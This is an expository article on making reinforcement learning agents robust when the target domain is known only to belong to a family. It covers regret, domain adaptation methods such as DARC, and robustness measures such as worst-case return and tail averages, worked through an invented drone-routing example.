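# Making reinforcement learning agents robust when the target domain is known only to belong to a family

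## A target known only as one of many possible domains

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Trials are often too expensive or dangerous to run where the agent will work, so developers of robots and vehicles commonly train it in a simulator before moving it. The simulator never matches reality exactly, and the mismatch can make an agent that does well in simulation fail in reality. In an example adapted from *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020), a driver that learns to corner hard on a dry racetrack will crash on an icy road.

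A developer who can train an agent on the icy road can prepare it for ice. The problem is harder when the developer knows only that the road will be one of many, somewhere between dry and frozen, and has no experience from it at training time. The agent then has to perform acceptably on arrival, which researchers call zero-shot transfer. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines this setting as excluding both further training in the new environment and data from it, although an agent may still adjust its behaviour within a single run.

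### Domains, returns and regret

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a distribution $\rho$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the policy for $H$ steps, and the return is the sum of its rewards.

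An MDP describes a single, fully specified environment: a domain. To describe many at once, let a domain parameter $\theta$ stand for whatever may differ between them, such as friction or wind strength. Each value of $\theta$ fixes its own transition probabilities $P_\theta$ and so picks out one domain, and the set $\Theta$ of allowed values gives a family of domains. The expected return of policy $\pi$ in domain $\theta$ is

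$$J(\pi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad s_0\sim\rho,\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; $\gamma=1$ means no discounting.

This notation goes back to Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. Their motivating case was a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, gender or device. They called such a hidden, unchanging influence the context, and defined a contextual MDP as a function that assigns an MDP to every context, with the same states and actions throughout. At the start of each episode the environment picks a context "in a random, adversarial or any other fashion". The context can determine the transition probabilities, the reward and the distribution of starting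 states. Kirk and colleagues later widened the definition to let the context also govern what the agent observes, and added a probability distribution $p$ over contexts, which Hallak and colleagues had deliberately left out. Whether such a distribution is assumed determines what a designer can promise about a trained policy.

A low return may mean that the policy is poor or merely that the domain is hard. Regret separates the two by comparing the policy with the best one for the same domain:

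$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\theta)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\theta)-J(\pi,\theta).$$

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, call this quantity the sim-to-real gap when $\theta$ is the real environment. It is a demanding standard because the policy on the left of the subtraction can suit a domain that the agent has never identified. Hallak and colleagues, who compare their learner with an all-knowing agent, point out that the learner is certain to incur some loss in every new episode until it has worked out the context. Its total regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes, however well it does.

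### Three routes and an unknown wind

Take an invented case. A delivery drone can reach an address by a short route over open water, a long route behind a ridge, or a middle route that is exposed for part of the way. The domain parameter is the wind, which is calm, moderate or strong and stays the same for the whole flight. The expected returns, in arbitrary units that combine speed, battery use and the risk of damage, are these:

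| Route | Calm | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Middle | 8.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Long | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The short route is best in calm or moderate wind, and the long route is best in strong wind, where a drone on the short route has a regret of 5 − 2 = 3. The middle route is never the best. Since the drone must choose a route before take-off without knowing the wind, no route guarantees zero regret, and comparing whole rows of the table requires a measure of robustness.

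A wind gauge on the launch pad would remove the difficulty, since the drone could then pick the best entry in each column. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024) make the same point about a robot carrying a load in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The robot can adapt at once if it has a weight sensor, but otherwise it has to infer the weight from the results of its earlier actions. An agent that does this follows a history-dependent policy, which chooses actions based on past observations and actions as well as the current state. The drone in the table has no history when it chooses.

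### What can differ between domains

Wind changes the dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities. Other differences between domains don't affect the dynamics and need different remedies. A change in appearance, such as dusk instead of noon, alters what the camera records. As long as the image still contains the information the agent needs, the best actions stay the same, and a policy can learn to ignore the lighting without performing worse. A policy can't safely ignore the wind in the same way, because a strong wind changes the best route.

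A new starting state puts the agent elsewhere in the same environment, such as on a different launch pad, from which it may enter states it never visited in training. A new layout changes the environment itself, for example by moving a maze's corridors or adding a tower to a city. Kirk and colleagues group both under variation in the state, which makes sense if the state records where every object stands, but they can be quite different problems for a designer. Friction and launch position vary along a scale, so a test value can fall slightly outside the training range. Many game benchmarks generate their layouts from a random seed, and consecutive seeds give layouts no more alike than any other two seeds do. The reward may also change when the agent gets a new goal, and a single policy then usually needs some signal of what the goal is.

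Published tests cover these differences unevenly. Of the 55 test environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics; only one varies the dynamics alone. They say this imbalance arises because recolouring or rearranging a scene is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. A good score on a popular benchmark may therefore be weak evidence that an agent can handle changes in wind or friction.

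*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a suite of robustness tests, classifies disturbances by where they enter: the agent's observation, its action, or the environment. This classification overlaps with the one above. For example, a worn motor that delivers less thrust than the drone commands disturbs the action, but it also changes the dynamics from the agent's side, because the same command now leads to different next states. Like the drone table, the analysis in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) isolates the dynamics by holding the reward function fixed across the family.

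### What the designer knows about the target

The agent is trained in source domains and then deployed in a target domain. The designer's knowledge of the target limits what anyone can guarantee about the policy, whatever the training method.

A designer is best placed with access to the target itself. Eysenbach and colleagues define domain adaptation as learning from plentiful interaction with a source and a small amount with the target. The designer can then aim for low regret in that particular target. They prove a guarantee of this kind, for that domain only, assuming among other things that the target's best policy would earn about the same return in the source. Recorded data can partly replace live access. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) fit a distribution over simulator parameters to a log of transitions from the real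 system, and prove that the fitted distribution concentrates on the true parameter as the log grows. Their proof assumes that the true parameter lies within the simulator's range and that the logged transitions are enough to distinguish it from every alternative.

Without any target data, the designer may still know how often each domain occurs. Years of weather records might show calm air on 50% of days, moderate wind on 30% and strong wind on 20% (again invented figures). The natural quantity is then the average over the distribution,

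$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\theta)\right],$$

which for the middle route is 0.5 × 8.5 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 7.05. The designer can promise this figure as a long-run mean, and can add a statement of probability: on one day in five the expected return drops to 3.5. Neither statement protects the customer whose parcel travels on the windy day.

The usual formal model for this situation is the latent MDP, in which the environment draws a hidden domain at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. This model does not cover wind that picks up halfway through a flight. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) treats that as a separate setting, where the context switches between values during the episode. In that setting, an estimate of the wind made at take-off can be out of date by the time the drone is over the water.

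The distribution used in training need not predict the target domain. Chen and colleagues train on domains drawn uniformly from a simulator's range, but they model the real environment as one fixed member of that range, unknown to the designer, rather than as another random draw. By contrast, according to *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023), earlier methods based on randomized training, learning to adapt quickly, or estimating the system's parameters all assume that source and target come from the same distribution.

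That assumption can fail even when every domain is familiar. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) write $p_{\text{train}}$ for the distribution over contexts in training and $p_{\text{eval}}$ for the distribution in use, and attribute the transfer problem to the difference between them. If the drone company expands to a coast where the wind is strong on 50% of days and calm on only 20%, the middle route's average falls from 7.05 to 5.55, although no entry in the table has changed. The problem is different when the domain is fixed but unknown. If the company serves a single valley where the wind always blows at one unknown strength, the middle route earns the same amount every day, either 8.5, 7 or 3.5, and never the average of the three.

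Often the designer can name the possible domains but has no basis for weighting them. An engineer may know from the data sheet that friction lies between two values and know nothing more. The promise has to hold in every member of the family, and its simplest form is the worst-case return,

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}J(\pi,\theta).$$

The middle route's worst case is 3.5 in both the valley and on the coast, since reweighting the columns cannot lower the smallest entry. A guarantee about regret can take the same form. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) calls a policy $(U,\epsilon)$-optimal if, in every context in the set $U$, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the best that any policy could achieve there. Hallak and colleagues suggest the worst-case objective for episodes too short to reveal the context. The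 drone is an extreme example because it commits to a route before take-off. The drawback of this objective is that a single bad domain determines its value, however rarely that domain occurs.

All of this assumes that the family contains the target. *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (Awad, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) states that worst-case training guarantees a lower bound on return when the target's transition probabilities lie within the set that the method allowed for. The figure of 3.5 is therefore not guaranteed in a storm stronger than any in the table.

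A designer can easily leave the family without noticing, particularly when more than one parameter varies. If the company trains its drone with heavy parcels in calm air and light parcels in strong wind, a heavy parcel in strong wind is a new combination of familiar values. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation and distinguish it from extrapolation, where a parameter moves outside the region that training spans. Whether a domain belongs to the family also depends on how widely the designer trained. Hamed and colleagues trained on five progressively wider ranges and kept one shifted set of test conditions fixed. Those conditions lay outside the two narrowest ranges, partly inside the third, and wholly inside the two widest.

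What can anyone promise beyond the edge? From the bare definition of a contextual MDP, probably nothing. Kirk and colleagues argue, without offering a proof, that one can always construct families in which the seen contexts reveal nothing about the unseen ones. Chapman and colleagues likewise call generalization from a few contexts impossible without added structure. Smoothness is one such structure, and they use it to prove a limited result. Let $Q$ be the expected discounted return from a given state and first action. If two domains share a reward function, and their next-state distributions never differ by more than $\delta$ (in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other), then the values of one fixed policy satisfy

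$$\left|Q_1-Q_2\right|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\gamma\,(1+L_\pi)\,\|r\|\,\delta}{1-\gamma\max\left(1,\;L_P(1+L_\pi)\right)}.$$

Here $L_\pi$ measures how sharply the policy's actions change with the state, and $L_P$ measures how sharply the next state changes with the current state and action. $\|r\|$ is the larger of the reward's largest absolute value and its steepest slope. The theorem also requires $\gamma L_P(1+L_\pi)<1$ in both domains.

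So a policy that performs well at the edge of the family keeps most of its value slightly beyond it. With $\gamma=0.9$, $L_P=1$ and $\|r\|=1$, the bound for a policy that acts the same way in every state is $90\delta$. Values in such a problem lie between −10 and 10, so they can't differ by more than 20, and the bound is informative only for $\delta$ below about 0.22. If the policy responds even mildly to the state, with $L_\pi=0.1$, the bound becomes $990\delta$ and is informative only for $\delta$ below about 0.02.

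Awad and colleagues warn that enlarging the family until it includes a distant target tends to produce an overly cautious policy, which may then do poorly in the target itself. They instead centre a smaller set on an estimate of the target, built from prior knowledge of how source and target are related and a limited sample of target transitions. A designer without such a sample has to choose the set's centre and size from prior knowledge alone.

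## Why domain adaptation methods need a known target

Domain adaptation methods work by comparing the source with the target, so they need data from a particular target. The sample can often be small, and a few thousand recorded steps may be enough, compared with a million from the source. But the methods can't be applied until the target is known. The same restriction applies outside reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Estimating Workload* (2024) notes that most domain adaptation techniques transfer a model from one source to one target, and rejects them for tasks that aren't known in advance.

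### DARC: correcting the reward for one target

The dependence on a known target is easiest to see in DARC (Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers), the main algorithm in the off-dynamics paper by Eysenbach and colleagues. The agent trains in the source but loses reward for transitions that would be unlikely in the target. In one of the paper's examples, a wall blocks the direct path in the target but is missing from the source. The agent loses reward for taking the direct path, so it learns to walk around a wall that it never encounters during training.

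The derivation starts from two distributions over trajectories, where a trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The source and target differ only in their transition probabilities, $P_{\text{src}}$ and $P_{\text{tar}}$. An ideal agent would produce trajectories that follow the target's dynamics and become exponentially more likely as their return rises:

$$p(\tau)\;\propto\;\rho(s_0)\prod_t P_{\text{tar}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

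The real agent, practising in the source with policy $\pi$, produces

$$q(\tau)=\rho(s_0)\prod_t P_{\text{src}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

DARC looks for the policy that brings $q$ closest to $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over trajectories drawn from $q$. The starting-state terms cancel. Minimizing what remains is the same as maximizing

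$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)+\Delta r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

$$\Delta r(s,a,s')=\log P_{\text{tar}}(s'\mid s,a)-\log P_{\text{src}}(s'\mid s,a).$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ rewards the policy for varying its actions, as several standard algorithms already do. The new term, $\Delta r$, is zero where the two domains agree, negative for transitions that the source produces too often, and positive for those it produces too rarely.

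Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.5 in the source and 0.9 in the target. DARC then adds $\log(0.9/0.5)\approx0.59$ to the reward after a success and $\log(0.1/0.5)\approx-1.61$ after a failure. Since each outcome occurs half the time in the source, the average correction is −0.51. The average is never positive, because it equals minus the KL divergence between the two outcome distributions. DARC therefore discourages any action whose outcomes differ between the domains, even when, as here, the action works better in the target.

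Computing $\Delta r$ directly would require both sets of transition probabilities. DARC avoids estimating them by training two classifiers to guess which domain a piece of data came from. One classifier sees the state, the action and the next state, while the other sees only the state and the action. Bayes' rule links their outputs:

$$\frac{p(\text{tar}\mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{src}\mid s,a,s')}=\frac{P_{\text{tar}}(s'\mid s,a)}{P_{\text{src}}(s'\mid s,a)}\cdot\frac{p(\text{tar}\mid s,a)}{p(\text{src}\mid s,a)}.$$

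$\Delta r$ is the first classifier's log-odds minus the second's. Suppose the agent has tried the action above 1,000 times in the source and 100 times in the target, with 500 and 90 successes. The first classifier sees the outcome, so after a success its odds that the trial came from the target are 90 to 500, or 0.18. The second doesn't see the outcome, so its odds are 100 to 1,000, or 0.1. The ratio is 1.8, and its logarithm is the correction of 0.59. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds removes the effect of having tried the action more often in one domain than in the other. Without the 100 target trials, neither classifier would have any target data to distinguish from the source data.

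Domain adaptation can work with few target trials. Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on four simulated tasks, including three in which the robot had a crippled joint only in the target. DARC collected about ten source transitions for each target transition. On three of the four tasks, it matched or beat the final performance of an agent trained directly in the target, using a fifth to a tenth as much target experience. It did considerably worse without the second classifier, and the classifiers needed noise added to their inputs to avoid overfitting the small target sample.

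The method also assumes that the source can produce everything the target can:

$$P_{\text{tar}}(s'\mid s,a)>0\;\Longrightarrow\;P_{\text{src}}(s'\mid s,a)>0.$$

Without this support assumption, the target's best policy might rely on transitions that practice in the source could never produce. The source may still allow transitions that the target forbids. DARC did succeed on a task that slightly broke the assumption, where a simulated cheetah could bounce off an obstacle only in the target. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Dynamics-Aware Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same assumption and pair of classifiers for agents that learn skills without a given reward, again with limited trials in one target.

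DARC's guarantee compares its policy with $\pi^*$, the best policy for the target. Write $\tilde J_{\text{tar}}$ for the expected return in the target plus the entropy bonus, and $R_{\max}$ for the largest such total on any trajectory. Then

$$\tilde J_{\text{tar}}(\pi_{\text{DARC}})\;\ge\;\tilde J_{\text{tar}}(\pi^*)-4R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the maximum total KL divergence, over an episode, between a policy's transitions in the two domains. The bound loosens quickly as $\epsilon$ grows. With $R_{\max}=10$, it allows a loss of 4 at $\epsilon=0.02$, and a single use of the action above adds 0.51 to the divergence.

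The theorem requires only that the returns of $\pi^*$ in the two domains differ by at most $2R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. The proof uses a stronger condition, that $\pi^*$ itself stays within the divergence limit $\epsilon$, which equal returns don't imply. For example, a drone might earn the same reward whichever way it drifts, in a wind that nearly always blows left in the source and right in the target. Its best policy earns the same in both domains, yet DARC penalizes it heavily. It is safest to read the guarantee as covering a target whose best policy mostly uses transitions that the source shares. Under either reading, the condition concerns a single $P_{\text{tar}}$.

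### Where target data enters other methods

Most recent work learns from fixed logs instead of live interaction, but the problem still has a single target. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the problem with one source dataset and one smaller target dataset. According to *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), existing methods judge how useful source data is mainly by how closely source transitions resemble target transitions.

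Filtering methods apply this principle by discarding the source transitions that fit the target badly. Some score the fit with a learned representation. Others use optimal transport, which measures the effort of turning one set of samples into another, or compare the estimated values of the next states. The usual justification is a bound on how much one policy's return can change between the domains,

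$$\left|J_{\text{tar}}(\pi)-J_{\text{src}}(\pi)\right|\le\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sup_{s,a}D_{\text{TV}}\big(P_{\text{src}}(\cdot\mid s,a),P_{\text{tar}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability that the two domains give to any event. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $r_{\max}=1$ the factor in front is 180, and the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.11. For the action that succeeds half the time in the source and 90% of the time in the target, the distance is 0.4.

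Data that closely matches the target's dynamics can still be poor. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) mixed random actions by the target, a robot of normal build, with expert data from a hopping robot with an enlarged head. A filter that looked only at dynamics kept just the random data, and the resulting policy scored 39. When the filter also considered how good the actions were, the score rose to 67.

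Other methods use target data to learn what normal transitions look like in the target domain. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch* (Lyu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trains two encoders on target data alone, so that the encoding of a state and action lies close to the encoding of the next state. It then applies the encoders to source transitions and subtracts the mismatch between the two encodings from the reward. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) rewrites the source transitions themselves. A model fitted to the target supplies the action that would have produced the same change of state there, and a second target model selects which corrections to keep.

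*MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that penalties and filters both steer learning towards the parts of the problem where source and target agree, while the target's best behaviour may lie elsewhere. MOBODY instead learns a model of the target's dynamics and trains the policy partly on target experience generated by that model. Five thousand target transitions are too few to fit a good model on their own, so the model also learns from source data. MOBODY assumes that the two domains need different actions to produce the same movement. It therefore uses a separate action encoder for each domain, but the same state encoder and the same function for predicting the next state.

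Guo and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, multiplying gravity or friction by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5, which makes 32 targets. They used three random seeds for each target, with a million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions per run. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert trained in the target, MOBODY averaged about 45 and the next best method, REAG, about 31. MOBODY's advantage varied by task. For a two-legged walker under fivefold gravity, it scored 46, with a large spread between seeds, while no other method scored above 6. For the hopping robot under fivefold gravity, every method scored below 10. On some tasks a rival clearly beat MOBODY, for example by 109 to 70 on the simulated cheetah at half friction.

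The 32 targets in this experiment are separate adaptation problems, each with its own target log. The average score of 45 measures performance in domains the method had already sampled, so a designer with an unknown target can't use it to estimate the score in a domain outside those 32.

### What happens when the designer pools several targets

A designer with logs from several members of the family may be tempted to merge them and treat the result as the target. Return to the action that succeeds with probability 0.5 in the source. In target A it succeeds with probability 0.9, and in target B with probability 0.1. DARC's corrections are these:

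| | Target A | Target B | A and B pooled equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Correction after a success | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Correction after a failure | −1.61 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Average correction in the source | −0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |

Both targets differ sharply from the source, yet the pooled correction is zero. More data would not help, because the pool contains the same mixture of successes and failures as the source, so the classifiers' output is already correct. The cancellation is exact here because the numbers are symmetric. More generally, because KL divergence is convex, the average penalty computed from a pool cannot exceed the average of the separate penalties, weighted in the same way.

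The consequences depend on what other actions are available. Suppose a success is worth 1 and a safe action yields 0.4 in every domain. An agent trained with the pooled correction values the risky action at 0.5 and takes it, but in target B it yields 0.1. The correction for B alone would have lowered the risky action's value to about zero, so the agent would have preferred the safe one.

The pooled success probability of 0.5 is the correct average over A and B for a single attempt. But if the domain stays fixed during an episode, repeated attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the agent needs at least one success in three tries. The pooled dynamics put the chance at 87.5%, while the true chance is 99.9% in A and 27.1% in B, which averages 63.5%. Pooling gets even the average wrong because it treats the domain as if it were redrawn at every step.

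The pooled success rate also depends on how much data the designer logged in each target. If three quarters of the trials come from A, the pooled rate is 0.7, which matches neither target. A learned model has the same problem. MOBODY fits its predictions by minimizing squared error, which makes them averages over the data. If the wind pushes a drone two metres left in one target and two metres right in the other, a model fitted to the merged log without domain labels will predict no drift. Similarly, Guo and colleagues report that dynamics fitted to merged source and target data resemble those of the source, which supplies most of the transitions.

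Keeping each sampled target's logs separate avoids these errors and produces one adapted policy per target. However, someone must still know which policy to use when the agent is deployed, and there may be no suitable policy for an unsampled domain.

### Features shared across several domains

Some researchers have tried to learn from several domains without averaging them. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same difficulty, that the target "may simply not be known in advance". An image model first learns to compress unlabelled pictures into a few numbers, with training that encourages each number to track a separate factor, such as wall colour or object type. The developers then freeze this model and train a policy on its output in the source domain. A change in wall colour should not affect the number for object type, so a policy that has learned that cans are good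 should still recognise them.

In one test the agent learned to collect cans and avoid hats in a green room, then had to do the same in a pink room. Other tests changed the object colours and camera angles in a robot arm task, or moved the agent from a simulated arm to a real one. Without adapting to any of these targets, it did significantly better than the second-best agent in most cases. The paper gives the median gain as both 270.3% and 2.7 times, which are not quite the same.

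So DARLA can do without target data, but only for some families. Its vision system needs training images in which the relevant factors vary independently. In the room test, those images showed every type of object in both rooms, so the designers had to know which factors would matter. The method also assumes that transitions and rewards are similar in source and target, so it can cope with a repainted room but not with a change in the wind.

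*AdaRL* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) allows the dynamics to change between domains. It learns a model from several source domains that share most of their structure, and a short vector holds whatever differs, such as the mass of a cart. This vector serves as the domain parameter $\theta$. The policy takes both the state and $\theta$ as inputs, so one policy covers all the domains. When the mass changes, the agent needs a value of $\theta$ for the new domain.

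AdaRL gets that value from a few target samples, and then needs no further policy training. It has reduced the demand for target data without removing it. It also assumes that the target introduces no new kind of change: a family of carts with different masses prepares the agent for another mass and not for a sticky wheel. The number of source domains matters as well. The paper's bound on the error in the learned values includes the term

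$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal{Q}\,\|\,\mathcal{P})+\log(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of domains, $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and the divergence measures how far the learned distribution over $\theta$ has moved from the one assumed at the outset. Even with a divergence of zero and $\delta=0.05$, this term is 0.81 for five domains and 0.20 for a hundred. For an error measured between 0 and 1, five domains promise almost nothing, however much data each supplies.

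### When adaptation remains the better choice

Adaptation is still reasonable when the target is available. A company whose drones serve one valley should measure the wind there. *Policy Transfer via Kinematic Domain Randomization and Adaptation* (2020) describes a policy that takes the robot's physical parameters as an extra input. In the target, a search over that input finds a good setting within a few trials, and the adapted policy can outperform one trained to cope with random variation. The benefit was not reliable, since policies that looked equally good in training differed in how well they transferred.

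Adaptation also helps only while the target stays the same. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a filtering method to train a hopping robot on a full set of expert target data and a million source transitions, then altered the target's mechanics. The policy lost 40.9% of its performance under a medium change and 72.4% under a hard one. With a tenth of the target data, it lost more at every level of change. They attribute this to the policy overfitting the dynamics in the target data, since a small dataset represents the target's dynamics poorly. The experiment covered only one robot and one method, but joint wear changes a real robot's mechanics in a similar way.

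Adaptation makes the most sense when the designer can safely sample the target before the agent has to perform, and expects the target to change little afterwards. The designer can also use target data to narrow the range of training domains, or to improve the estimate on which a worst-case method is centred. Without target data, the designer has to include the variation in training from the start and decide what counts as good performance across it.

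## Choosing a measure of robustness

To rank the drone's three routes, the designer must reduce each route's returns to a single number. The usual choices are the average return, the tail average, the worst-case return and the maximum regret. These measures lead to different choices of route because each depends on different assumptions about the target.

### Four objectives

When every training episode takes place in a randomly drawn domain, an ordinary learning algorithm maximizes the average return, $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}[J(\pi,\theta)]$. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approach, drawing new values for the uncertain physical parameters in each episode.

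A policy with a good average may still do badly in some domains. For that reason Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, maximize the tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR). This is the mean return over the fraction $\epsilon$ of domains where the policy does worst:

$$J_{\text{tail}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_{J(\pi,\theta)\le y}J(\pi,\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta,\qquad\text{with } y \text{ set so that}\quad \Pr\left[J(\pi,\theta)\le y\right]=\epsilon.$$

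The cutoff $y$ depends on the policy, so the tails of two policies may contain different domains.

The worst-case return, $\min_{\theta\in\Theta}J(\pi,\theta)$, uses no probabilities. Nor does the maximum regret, which is the policy's largest regret in any domain of the family:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\max}(\pi)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\theta).$$

A designer wants the returns high and the regret low. Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret is called minimax regret.

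These rules are older than reinforcement learning. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces equal weighting to Laplace, the worst-case rule to Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Leonard Savage.

### Ranking the drone's routes

Suppose the three winds are equally likely and the tail covers the worst two. Regret also requires the best return in each wind, which is 10 in calm air, 8 in moderate wind and 5 in strong wind. Subtracting each route's returns from these gives its regrets:

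| Route | Calm | Moderate | Strong | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 − 10 = 0 | 8 − 8 = 0 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Middle | 10 − 8.5 = 1.5 | 8 − 7 = 1 | 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Long | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 4 |

The other measures come straight from the returns:

| Route | Average | Tail average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (10 + 8 + 2)/3 = 6.67 | (8 + 2)/2 = 5 | 2 |
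| Middle | (8.5 + 7 + 3.5)/3 = 6.33 | (7 + 3.5)/2 = 5.25 | 3.5 |
| Long | (6 + 6 + 5)/3 = 5.67 | (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5 | 5 |

The short route has the best average, while the long route has the best tail average and the best worst case. The middle route has the smallest maximum regret, never falling more than 1.5 behind the best route for any domain.

Which route has the best tail average depends heavily on $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=3/4$, the tail also includes a quarter of the probability of each route's best wind, and the middle route leads with an average of 5.61, against 5.56 for the other two. At $\epsilon=4/5$, the short route leads. A designer who reports a tail average should therefore be able to justify a fraction of two thirds rather than four fifths.

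Published levels can be confusing because some papers state the fraction they keep and others the fraction they leave out. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) uses a level of 0.25, apparently meaning the worst quarter. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) reports both tail and average returns, and its level of 0.9 seems to mean the worst tenth.

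It also matters whether the tail consists of domains or of episodes. The EPOpt formula ranks domains by expected return, but the algorithm ranks individual simulated episodes, so its tail includes episodes that went badly by chance as well as those from hard domains. If a policy earns 0 or 20 with equal probability in every domain, its tail average over domains is 10 at any $\epsilon$, but the worst half of its episodes average 0.

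### Weighting domains by rank

A tail average gives full weight to domains below the cutoff and none to those above it. You, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning* (UOR-RL), replace the cutoff with a gradual weighting that the user chooses. They first rank each domain by how the policy performs there:

$$h(\pi,\theta)=\Pr_{\theta'\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\theta')\le J(\pi,\theta)\right].$$

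A rank near 0 marks one of the policy's worst domains, and a rank near 1 one of its best. A preference function $W$, which must never increase with rank, then sets the weights:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\theta)\,W\big(h(\pi,\theta)\big)\right],\qquad W(x)=(k+1)(1-x)^k.$$

At $k=0$ every domain has weight 1 and the measure is the average return. As $k$ grows, the weight concentrates on the lowest ranks and the measure approaches the worst case. At $k=21$, about 90% of the weight falls on the worst tenth of domains, so You et al. use that setting as a stand-in for the tail average over that tenth.

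With a finite list of domains, each one occupies a band of ranks as wide as its probability. Its weight is the integral of $W$ over that band. For three equally likely winds and $k=1$, the weights from worst to best are

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2=\tfrac{5}{9},\qquad \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2-\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2=\tfrac{3}{9},\qquad \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2=\tfrac{1}{9}.$$

The short route scores (5 × 2 + 3 × 8 + 1 × 10)/9 = 4.89. The same calculation for the other routes and two more values of $k$ gives:

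| $k$ | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.67 | 6.33 | 5.67 |
| 0.5 | 5.65 | 5.69 | 5.54 |
| 1 | 4.89 | 5.22 | 5.44 |

Each route is preferred at some value of $k$ within a modest range. Users are unlikely to have an opinion about $k$ itself, but they can judge the weights it implies. At $k=1$, for instance, one unit of return in a route's worst wind counts as much as five units in its best.

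UOR-RL still depends on a distribution over domains. You et al. prove that a slightly wrong distribution still gives a nearly optimal policy, but the permitted error shrinks quickly when several parameters vary. With three parameters, halving the acceptable loss cuts the permitted error to about an eighth. Their other version needs no distribution in advance but must observe the domain parameter in each training episode.

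### What an average assumes

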